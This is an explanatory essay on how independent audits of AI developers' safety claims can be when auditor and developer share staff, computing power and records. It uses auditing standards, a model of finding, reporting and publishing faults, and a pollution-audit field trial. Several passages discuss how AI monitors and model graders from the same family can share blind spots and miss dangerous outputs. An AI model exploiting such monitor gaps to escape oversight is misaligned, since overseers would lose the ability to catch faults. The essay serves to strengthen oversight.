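# Can an audit of an AI developer's safety claims be independent when auditor and developer share resources?

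## What makes an audit of a safety claim independent?

Developers of the most capable AI systems publish safety claims, which are statements that a model, safeguard or practice keeps a named risk below a stated level. A developer might claim, for example, that its model gives a novice no serious help in making a biological weapon. Customers, insurers and governments act on such claims, but few of them can test the claims themselves. Other industries address this problem with audits, in which someone checks a claim against evidence and a stated standard and reports a conclusion. Outsiders can rely on that conclusion only to the extent that the auditor is independent, meaning free from ties and pressures that could change what the auditor looks for, concludes or reports.

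Independence is hard to arrange because the developer controls most of what an auditor needs. In a hypothetical case, a developer announces that its new model falls below the danger threshold for biological weapons, citing tests run by its own staff. It asks a team of six to check the claim. Two of the six are on loan from the developer's safety group, because nobody else knows how the test software works. The team runs its experiments on the developer's computers, because the company will not let the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) leave its premises. The tests produced about 40,000 transcripts, too many to read, so the team uses the developer's model to sort them and flag the worrying ones. After a month, the team reports that the claim holds up.

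A reader would struggle to judge from the published report alone how much to believe it, because it would look much the same in several different cases. The team may have been careful and right. It may have missed a fault in a transcript that the model never flagged. Or someone may have found the fault, but a colleague played it down, or somebody at the company cut the paragraph about it from the draft.

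### Kinds of check and kinds of checker

"The team tested the model" can describe an evaluation, a verification or an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Verification is narrower and confirms whether one specific claim or property is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards.

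In the invented case, the developer's staff evaluated the model by asking it questions about pathogens and scoring the answers. If the team of six reruns those questions and gets the same score, it has verified the score, but the same test can give the same wrong answer twice. Auditors would also have to check whether the test measures the danger at all, whether the tested model is the one the company released, who set the threshold and when, and whether other tests were run but their results never published. Presumably for reasons like these, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own metrics and criteria, not merely validate an approach the company has already picked.

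Auditors can also be internal or external to the organisation they audit. Schuett (2023) points out in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* that "internal audit" is ambiguous. In the loose sense, it is any audit that an organisation's own people carry out, and their findings may go no further than a research lead or the legal team. In the professional sense, it is a standing team that assesses how the organisation manages risk, reports to the board of directors, and works without interference from senior managers. The professional sense is the useful one, because the loose sense also covers a safety group that rechecks its own department's tests and has no protection from management interference.

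An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside the developer, with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Four of the six people in the hypothetical team fit that description. The two on loan fit none of these roles because they are employees of the company whose claim they are checking, even if they are called part of an outside team.

### Independence of mind and independence in appearance

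The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sets out requirements for auditor independence in *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), the current edition of what auditors call the Yellow Book. These standards are for audits of public bodies and public money, and they do not bind an AI company's assessors, but they are worth borrowing because they are specific.

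GAO's *Independence*, the part of the Yellow Book on this subject, distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. Independence of mind is the state of mind in which an auditor can work without influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance is the absence of circumstances that would lead "a reasonable and informed third party" to conclude that something had compromised the auditor's integrity, objectivity or professional scepticism. An auditor can have one without the other. For example, an employee on loan from the developer may be the most sceptical member of the audit team but still appear loyal to the company, while a consultant with no visible tie to the developer may secretly hope for a job there.

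The appearance of independence matters as well as the auditor's state of mind, because readers cannot inspect that state of mind and can judge it only from the circumstances of the audit. If those circumstances give reason to doubt the auditor's independence, readers cannot tell an honest finding from a dishonest one, so the honest finding is no more useful to them.

The third party in GAO's test is a hypothetical person with the skill and experience to judge the auditor's work, who weighs every relevant fact that the auditor knows or could reasonably be expected to know, including any safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers usually grant non-public access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. An actual reader of such an assessment therefore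 lacks the facts that GAO's third party is assumed to have.

### The threats in the Yellow Book

GAO does not forbid every tie between auditor and audited. It asks auditors to identify threats to their independence, to weigh them singly and together, and to apply safeguards until the informed third party would probably accept the auditor as independent. GAO lists seven kinds of threat. Five of them bear directly on an auditor who shares resources with a developer. (The remaining two are bias from political or other convictions, and taking over management's own functions.)

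A *self-interest threat* is the danger that a financial or other interest will sway the auditor. GAO's examples include undue dependence on income from one audited entity and a team member who is negotiating for a job there. The interest can be small and innocent. *Updating Government Auditing Standards*, GAO's plain-language account of the standards, gives the example of an auditor enrolled in a federal small-business loan programme, who should not audit that programme. GAO has its own analysts and auditors attest to their independence every two weeks.

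Someone who judges their own earlier work faces a *self-review threat*. GAO's examples include reporting on a system after designing it, having prepared the original data, and having recently worked for the audited entity in a post with significant influence over the subject of the audit. If the two staff on loan wrote the test software, they clearly face this threat. The analogy to the model that sorts the transcripts is loose, because GAO's rules concern people and organisations, but a model that gives a dangerous answer without classing it as dangerous may well misclassify the same answer when the team uses it as a filter.

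A close or long relationship with the audited entity's people is enough to create a *familiarity threat*, even if no money changes hands. GAO gives the example of senior audit staff who have a long association with the entity. Embedded assessors are exposed to this threat by design because they spend their days among the people whose work they judge.

The *undue influence threat* covers pressure from outside the audit organisation. GAO's examples include interference with the scope of the work or the choice of procedures, unreasonable time limits, restrictions on funds or other resources, authority to overrule the report's contents, and the threat of replacing an auditor over a disagreement. Several of these can limit an audit without anyone changing the auditor's conclusions. For example, a developer that gives the audit team a small quota of computing time limits how many experiments the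 team can run, even if the developer never reads the draft report.

Last, a *structural threat* arises from the audit function's place in the organisation, for example inside the reporting line of the area it audits. The staff on loan will return to a manager whose group produced the claim. GAO accepts that a government entity's internal auditors can be structurally independent if they report to the top of the organisation and work outside the unit they examine, but only for internal reporting. This kind of independence is valuable to a board, but a published safety claim is addressed to people outside the company, and for them it is not enough by itself.

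GAO requires auditors to be independent of the party responsible for the subject of the audit, but not of the party that requested it. When a legislature orders an audit of an executive agency, for example, the auditors must be independent of the agency but not of the legislature. A developer that commissions a check of its own safety claim is both parties, so under this rule the auditor would have to be independent of the developer even though the developer requested the audit.

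GAO suggests several safeguards against threats to an auditor's independence, including having another audit organisation redo part of the work, having an uninvolved auditor review it, and taking the conflicted person off the team. If no safeguard reduces the threat to an acceptable level, the auditors should conclude that their independence is impaired. In the invented case, the obvious safeguard is to take the two loaned employees off the team. That would make the team look more independent, but it might find less because only those two employees understand the test software.

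### Finding a fault, reporting it and publishing it

Weighing that trade requires some measure of what an audit achieves. The classic one comes from accounting, where DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the "market-assessed joint probability" that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Montenegro and Bras (2018), who quote this definition in *A Review of the Concept and Measures of Audit Quality*, explain that discovery depends on the auditor's competence and reporting on the auditor's independence. They also say that no definition of audit quality is universally accepted. DeAngelo's is useful because it distinguishes an auditor who misses a fault from one who sees it and keeps quiet.

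"Market-assessed" means that the probability is the one outsiders assign, since they cannot watch the audit. DeAngelo expected them to trust large firms more. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, explain her argument. An auditor bids low to win a client and makes the money back from later fees, so a client can put pressure on the auditor by threatening to leave. But a large firm that gives in to one client risks losing the later fees from all its others if the malfeasance becomes known. Simunic and Stein were not persuaded, because nobody had shown empirically that auditing has the steep learning curve the argument needs, and they found the link between what a firm stands to lose and its chance of *discovering* a breach very vague. Even if DeAngelo was right, her argument offers little reassurance about AI, because there are few leading developers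 and an assessor therefore cannot have many other clients to lose.

DeAngelo's definition stops at the auditor's report. That is not far enough for a safety claim, because the report may pass through the developer's hands before the public sees it. So the definition needs a third factor, which is not DeAngelo's. Suppose a fault exists, and let

- *d* be the chance that the auditor finds it,
- *r* be the chance that an auditor who has found it puts it in the report,
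- *s* be the chance that a finding in the report survives to publication intact.

The chance that the fault reaches the public is then *d* × *r* × *s*. Deciding whether a finding is "intact" takes some judgment. A finding survives intact if the developer corrects a wrong date or removes a dangerous laboratory detail, but not if softer wording would lead an ordinary reader to miss it.

The numbers in the table are all invented. An outsider who works only from the public product finds 30% of faults, reports 95% of those, and publishes without needing anyone's approval. An insider with good access finds 70% of faults but reports only half of them. The table shows the insider twice, once where the developer publishes the report as written and once where the developer's edits leave only 60% of the reported findings. The last column assumes that the reader initially saw a 20% chance that the claim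 hid a fault, and that auditors never raise a false alarm.

| Auditor | *d* | *r* | *s* | Chance a fault reaches the public | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.285 | 15.2% |
| Insider, published as written | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 | 14.0% |
| Insider, edited by the developer | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 16.5% |

The last column is easiest to follow with a thousand claims. The reader starts by assuming that 200 are faulty and 800 are sound. The outsider exposes 57 of the faulty claims, so the other 143 get a clean report, as do the 800 sound ones. The share of clean reports that cover a faulty claim is therefore 143 out of 943, or 15.2%. In general, if *p* is the starting suspicion and *q* is *d* × *r* × *s*, the suspicion remaining after a clean report is *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*). Simunic and Stein reasoned similarly about company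 accounts. They treated an auditor's credibility as the statistical power of the auditor's tests, and argued that an audit firm's brand name leads readers to revise their prior estimate of the probability that the accounts contain a material error.

In this example, the insider withholds half of what they find but still does better than the almost perfectly candid outsider because of their access, as long as nobody edits the report. That advantage disappears once *s* falls below about 0.81, meaning the developer's edits remove roughly one reported finding in five.

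None of the three clean reports should reassure anyone much, either. A reader who initially put the chance of a fault at 20% should still put it between 14% and 16.5% after a clean report. To bring that down to 5%, an audit would need about a 79% chance of making an existing fault public. The outsider could not get close to that by being more honest. Even if it reported every fault it found (*r* = 1), the reader's estimate would still be 14.9%, because the outsider can't report faults it did not find. If the insider reported every fault it found and the developer published them all, the estimate would drop to 7%.

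A reader usually cannot see *r* or *s*, which is why independence in appearance also matters. Someone who wrongly assumes that the insider's report was published as written will put the suspicion at 14% when it should be 16.5%. That error is small, but it is larger for better audits, which people have more reason to trust. If a very good auditor, with *d* and *r* both at 0.9, issues a clean report, the suspicion should fall to 4.5% if the developer publishes everything, but only to 11.4% if the developer edits out 40% of the findings.

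The figures illustrate how the factors combine, and real audits will be more complicated. Some reported faults are false alarms, and the factors affect one another. An auditor who expects the developer to cut a finding may not bother to write it down, which lowers *r*. A developer that knows it cannot edit the report may show the auditor less, which lowers *d*.

### Access against independence

There are decent arguments that moving a checker further inside a company raises *d*. Schuett observes that internal auditors work continuously while external ones usually take a snapshot, and that developers may be unwilling to show outsiders sensitive research. Internal auditors therefore learn more, including things like a company's norms and culture that appear in no document. He concludes that external audit should complement internal audit, not replace it. Brundage and colleagues note that a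 company's own statements may benefit from inside access but lack credibility, while outside assessors may have no conflict of interest but often cannot see enough to assess the risk. These are arguments rather than measurements, and Schuett concedes that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits of internal audit. Several of Brundage's co-authors also work for organisations that assess AI systems, which would gain from more demand for audits.

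Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which can be read roughly as a scale of *d*. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company at the lower levels, and could rule out material deception by the company at the highest. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and judge that the top two are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

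The developer often lends the auditor the resources that raise *d*, such as a desk, an account on the internal network, computing time, or two colleagues who know the software. When the developer can withdraw these at will, an auditor who knows this has a reason to be lenient and is therefore less independent, so *r* may fall as *d* rises.

The law can guarantee an auditor's access to the organisation it audits. GAO lists legal provisions that can make a government audit body structurally independent. These include access to records and officials, and protections that stop the audited entity from abolishing the audit body or interfering with the scope, timing or findings of an audit. An auditor with all of these can examine an agency without relying on its goodwill. An assessor who enters an AI company under a private contract has only the access the company agreed to, for as long as the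 contract runs.

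## What do auditor and audited share inside an AI company?

Professional standards entitle an internal audit team to access every record, system and employee it needs, so it does not need a contract to get that access. A chief audit executive leads the team and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. The team stays separate from the people who build the products and those who manage the risks, because it has to judge the work of both. But its members are paid by the company they audit and work on its computers, so they have more ties to it than most outsiders do.

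### Why a board would want its own auditor

Schuett made the case for such a team in 2023, when public information showed no sign of one at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. His most interesting argument is that it would help the board. Many directors work part-time and learn about risk from senior managers, who may have reasons not to be fully candid. A head of research whose career would benefit from a release, for example, might play down its dangers. A chief audit executive can tell the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are, which may rest on a flawed method. The team would also give whistleblowers somewhere to report their concerns.

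Schuett cites a survey in which 86% of 51 experts agreed that developers of this kind should have an internal audit team. This shows support for the idea but doesn't show that such teams work. He also warns that the benefits depend on the auditors' ability and willingness to identify bad practice, and the resources they share with the company can weaken both.

### Scope, staffing, timing and access

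*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines the choices a developer would face in setting up an internal audit team. Its ratings of the options are judgments based on auditing standards and cases from other industries, not measurements.

The first choice is what to audit. In a model-level audit, the team checks whether the tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can really do, and whether its filters withstand attacks. These findings bear most directly on a safety claim, but they go out of date quickly because people keep discovering ways around safeguards. A system-level audit covers the systems around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary security auditors have most of the skills for this, but they could not judge how dangerous the model is. A governance-level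 audit covers who decides on a release and who can stop it. It costs the least and stays valid longest, but it can miss serious problems. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident policies, yet it failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers then exploited.

Staffing affects independence most. An in-house team knows the company and keeps its secrets inside, but outsiders may think the company is just assessing itself. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may want to sell the company consulting or software, and the company has to share sensitive data with it. Gomez and colleagues prefer co-sourcing, in which an internal chief audit executive runs the programme and brings in outside specialists for particular audits.

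Their analysis gives little attention to a weakness of co-sourcing. They count it as an advantage that the company can show its most sensitive material only to the internal auditors, or even only to the chief audit executive, while the outside specialists work from validated answers and checklists. Having the specialists' names on the audit would then make it look more independent, but they could not find a fault that the internal auditors had missed in the restricted material.

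Audits are hard to time because AI developers move faster than auditors usually do. Companies in other industries typically audit their high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, so about three new models could appear between annual audits. They consider annual audits adequate for governance and stable systems, and suggest more frequent audits where the risk is highest. After an incident, a team could do a narrower review in six to eight weeks. Software could also check some controls continuously, but someone would need to verify that it works correctly.

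The remaining choice is what the auditors may see. Organisation charts and policies show what a company intends to do, and written procedures show how. To learn what happens in practice, auditors need interviews and incident records. Gomez and colleagues cite audits of Boeing's 737 MAX that found staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. To check the model itself, auditors also need technical material such as evaluation results, system logs and sometimes the model's weights. If the company withholds that material, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

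### What the EU Code asks for and what companies describe

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes part of this arrangement. Under commitment 8, signatories must assign responsibility for managing systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit grades nine AI companies, paraphrases the relevant measures. Each signatory designates someone, such as a chief audit executive or head of internal audit, to assure the board that its processes for these risks are adequate. Internal audit and, "where appropriate", external auditors support that person. Those responsible should get enough staff, money, computing power and information. The Code also lists structural independence and protection from retaliation as examples of a healthy risk culture.

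Gomez and colleagues note that the Code lets the company decide how to staff and organise the assurance role. A signatory could therefore comply with a small team of employees who report their findings only to the board.

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine AI developers up to 3 June 2026. On that evidence, none had publicly described an internal audit function for model safety. The institute found no internal or external audit function in the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had published no framework of their own. For Anthropic, it lists a promise to commission a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures, but not of whether the results were sound. For OpenAI, it lists outside audits of security controls.

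Some of the developers may still have an internal audit team. Schuett found from company filings that Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta both appeared to have corporate internal audit teams. Those teams may look at AI safety or only at accounts and ordinary compliance, and outsiders cannot tell which from the frameworks. Meta's framework also mentions an "internal governance function" that periodically reviews risk management, which sounds close to internal audit, although the Future of Life Institute does not count it as such.

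Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy and receives reports of non-compliance. The same officer approves decisions to develop and deploy models, so the role is a management job. An auditor would have to be able to criticise those approvals.

### What pay, careers and equipment do to an audit

Shared resources can lower the chance that an auditor finds a fault (*d*), that the auditor reports it (*r*) or that the finding is published (*s*), and no single safeguard covers all three.

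**Salary and equity** mainly lower *r*. An auditor who holds shares in the developer may lose money if a finding delays a release. More money is at stake around a stock-market listing, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, November 2026) reported that Anthropic was planning what could be the biggest share offering ever. Gomez and colleagues say that in-house auditors need insulation from incentives tied to developing or deploying models. A fixed salary set by the audit committee would provide some insulation, but shares are harder to deal with because their value may still depend on releases. Salary and equity may also lower *d* a little if an auditor avoids looking where an expensive problem might be.

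**Careers** lower both *d* and *r*. Few people know enough about both frontier models and auditing to do this work, and the obvious recruits are the developer's own safety staff. An auditor from the safety team may have to check a control they helped design, and may overlook a flaw they missed the first time. If they hope to return to the team, they also have a reason not to embarrass a future manager. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before auditors check their former area, but this doesn't address the auditor's hope of returning.

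Too little **computing power** lowers *d*. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that outside testers had usage limits, though higher ones than ordinary customers. An internal team would have to compete with other parts of the company for the same machines. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in one sample week in July 2026, Anthropic gave safety work about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, relays Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training does. The 6% is therefore not a measure of effort on safety, and we can't infer from it how much computing power an auditor would get. If managers can cut an auditor's quota after an unwelcome finding, computing power also affects *r*.

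Outside assessors also share resources with developers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates models from the leading developers, is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work. But Chan and Huamani report that AI companies have given it access and tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage, and that METR uses them for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations.

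Sharing **premises and devices** can lower both *d* and *r*, although the evidence for this is mostly common sense. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors view sensitive material in monitored sessions or in tightly controlled "clean rooms". This makes theft harder but also creates a record of which files the auditor opened. If managers can read that record, they learn what the auditor suspects and have time to prepare an explanation. A worried engineer may also say less to an auditor over the company's chat system. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it does not log outside testers' inputs or the model's replies, and OpenAI said it can arrange to keep no data from outside testing on request, where technically feasible. An internal auditor would need similar protection for notes and interviews, with the board rather than management controlling access.

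**Logs and other records** lower *d* if the company decides what to keep and what to hand over. Even if the records are complete, their volume can cause an auditor to miss faults. According to Mint, Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent go to humans. An auditor who read only those 50 would see one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and no unflagged ones. To find out what the system misses, the auditor would have to draw a random sample from all the transcripts.

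Control of records can also affect *s*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions.

**Test code** lowers *d* if the auditor only reruns the developer's scoring program, along with any faults in it. To catch them, the auditor would have to read the program, write another one or score some answers by hand.

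Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code merged in May 2026 at more than 80%, and The Decoder reports a leadership estimate of over 90% when scripts and experimental code are included. An automated Claude reviewer also checks every proposed code change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. These figures aren't specific to safety tests, but it would be surprising if Claude had written none of the test code. Claude may well have written part of a test that measures Claude, with another copy of Claude reviewing the code.

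### When a developer's model rates its own work

A developer's model can also act as the analyst. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised.

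Claude also did the rating. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 describes the procedure in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned each a level of automation. The accuracy of the ratings matters because a developer could cite a low figure as evidence that people still direct the work, even though the index is not itself a safety claim.

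A separate copy of Claude gave the final rating, but two copies of a model, or two closely related models, are likely to share many habits of judgment. Suppose an engineer has the key idea for an experiment over lunch, then sends Claude a two-line request, and Claude produces 40 pages of logs. Claude might conclude from the written record that it led the work, and a second Claude reading the same record might well agree. The error could also go the other way if Claude tended to give people too much credit. In either case, repeating the procedure would probably give much the same answer.

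Repeated grading removes only the errors that vary from one run to the next. Suppose a model produces 1,000 dangerous transcripts and a copy of that model grades them. In 100 of them, the model does not recognise the kind of danger involved, so the grader misses it every time. The grader has a 20% chance of missing the danger in each of the other 900, independently on each pass. Suppose also that a human reader misses a random 30% of each group.

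| Check | Missed among the 100 | Missed among the 900 | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, one pass | 100 | 180 | 280 |
| Model, two passes | 100 | 36 | 136 |
| Model, three passes | 100 | 7 | 107 |
| Human alone | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Model, three passes, then human | 30 | 2 | 32 |

If *b* is the share of cases in the model's blind spot and *m* is its chance of missing any other case on one pass, the share the model still misses after *k* passes is *b* + (1 − *b*)*m*^*k*. This share falls towards *b* with more passes but never below it. In the example, *d* cannot exceed 90%, however often the team repeats the test.

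Repetition can also make the team overconfident. The fourth pass would find about six more dangerous transcripts and the fifth about one, so the team might reasonably conclude that it had found nearly everything when 100 were still undetected. The human reader misses more than one pass of the model, but is much more useful than a fourth pass because the human makes different mistakes. The benefit would be smaller if people shared some of the model's blind spots.

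Anthropic used a different kind of evidence in a study of how people work with Claude Code, its programming tool. A model read session transcripts and labelled the type of work in each. The researchers compared the labels with telemetry, which automatically records events such as changes to lines of code. More than 90% of the sessions the model labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. The telemetry doesn't depend on the model's reading of the transcript, so it can expose mistakes that a second reading by the same model would repeat. The check is narrow, though, because the 90% figure doesn't show how many coding sessions the model labelled as something else, and no comparable telemetry records whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous.

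OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that a "frontier-class reasoning model" monitors its internal coding agents by reading their full conversations and reasoning, and raises an alert when an action may break company policy or depart from what the user wanted. If that model comes from the same family as the agents, it may share their blind spots. An auditor could test this by planting known violations of several kinds and counting how many the monitor catches, but would need to devise them without the model's help.

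Gomez and colleagues warn of an "infinite regress", a phrase from earlier work on continuous auditing, in which every automated audit tool needs another tool to check it. A check that doesn't rely on another automated tool can end the regress, at least for a sample of cases. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic believes other developers could reproduce its index with their own data and third-party validation. Validators would learn little about Claude's errors by giving the same records to Claude. They would learn more if people rated a few hundred tasks after interviewing the engineers who did them.

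### The defence of checking in-house

Developers have good reasons to do much of the auditing themselves. Anthropic points out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development inside a company, so direct evidence has to come from within. Gomez and colleagues add that in-house auditors know how a safety process runs in practice and can check whether anyone fixed the problems they found. But outsiders then depend on the company for information. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the empirical evidence on AI's role in AI development as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

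Speed is a strong argument for automated monitoring. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and Raj reports that a monitor checked every action before they took it, usually within seconds. Human auditors could not check that many actions that quickly, whether or not they worked for Anthropic. But nobody needs a verdict on a published safety claim in seconds, so an auditor can take several weeks to find out how often the monitor fails while it keeps running.

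The security argument is about who should see sensitive information. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions to METR's assessment in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would reveal commercial secrets and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

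His argument concerns what the public may read, not who may do the checking. METR's staff do not work for Anthropic, yet they analysed its internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed its employees. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. A developer can therefore keep confidential information in-house and still let people it does not employ examine it.

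## How much does dependence change what auditors report?

Nobody has measured how much a developer's pay, staff or computers influence the people who check its safety claims. But researchers have measured the effect of dependence in other fields, and the strongest study is of factory pollution audits in India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed who chose and paid the auditors of several hundred factories in Gujarat, then compared the auditors' readings with independent ones.

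### The Gujarat trial

In 1996, the Gujarat High Court ordered factories in highly polluting industries to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory in the study hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for filing false readings.

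The regulator, the factories and the auditors all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories that disclosed their audit fees paid about 24,000 rupees ($480), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. So some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 eligible factories to a new audit system and left the rest in the old one. Each factory in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers drew by lot. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by making unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, and measuring the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew the odds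 of a recheck but not when one would happen.

In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Near the end of that year, the colleges also back-checked some factories in the old system, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the two systems' accuracy.

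Auditors in the old system had been making up numbers. For suspended particles in chimney gas, they reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, and placed 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks put only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. The auditors also reported fewer very clean factories than the back-checks found, probably because it costs less to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure a low one. Dependence made auditors keep quiet about breaches, and it also led some to skip the readings that could have revealed them.

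Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The published averages allow a rough estimate of *d* × *r*, the chance that an auditor finds an existing fault and reports it. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those averages, assuming for simplicity that auditors never reported a clean reading as a breach.

| System | Over the limit, by back-check | Over the limit, by auditor | Share of breaches reported | Share of "compliant" readings that hid a breach |
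|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory hires and pays | 44% | 16% | 35% | 34% |
| Lottery, central pay, back-checks, bonus | 39% | 33% | 86% | 8% |

When auditors reported that a pollutant was within the limit, they were wrong about one time in three under the old system and about one time in twelve under the new one. That difference is much larger than any in the invented example of the outsider and the insider. False reporting still continued under the new system, where auditors placed 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

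The new system seems to have changed how firms reported, rather than just attracting better auditors. Nine audit firms worked in both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two systems and found that the same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant in the new one. When they also subtracted the back-check readings, to allow for real differences in pollution, the within-firm estimate was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. Only a small part of the data allowed that comparison.

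The factories responded to the more truthful reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the researchers' own network, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. But according to the journal article, most of the fall was in water pollution, the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, and a few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

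Few additional factories came within the limit. The reductions came from the dirtiest ones, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. An accurate audit therefore gave the dirtiest factories much more reason to clean up than it gave the others.

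### Which part of the package worked?

The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from independence. Every factory in the new system got the lottery, central payment and back-checks together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The new system also paid auditors nearly twice the old price and gave them a real chance of being caught if they misreported. An auditor could have become more honest for either reason while still feeling loyal to the factory.

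Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If the regulator had only raised the fee, an auditor could have kept the extra money or passed some back to the factory. If it had only added back-checks, a lenient auditor would still have attracted clients. And if it had assigned auditors by lottery but set the fee too low, they could not have afforded to measure anything.

The evidence about individual parts is weaker. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling from season to season, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful, but it began for everyone at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. Auditors in the old system also seemed to report more accurately when a college had recently back-checked one of their factories.

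Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from an organisation that helped fund the trial, reports that the regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012 but didn't get the court's consent, which they needed, until 2015. The regulator's software now assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed fee. But as of 2019, officials themselves were still reviewing the audit reports, and nobody was going back to the factories to repeat the measurements. None of the officials gave 3ie a reason, but the brief suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain it.

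The trial did not test this version. It may still be much better than the old one, because a factory can no longer dismiss an auditor for reporting an unwelcome reading. But an auditor who skips the measurements, or takes money from the factory on the side, is less likely to be caught. The Gujarat trial is therefore evidence for combining central assignment, payment from a common fund and rechecking, but weaker evidence for proposals to assign or pay AI auditors this way without rechecking their work.

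### Auditors who believe their own biased judgments

Gujarat's auditors must often have known that their figures were false. But auditors can also sincerely reach the conclusion that suits their client. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments that looked for this effect.

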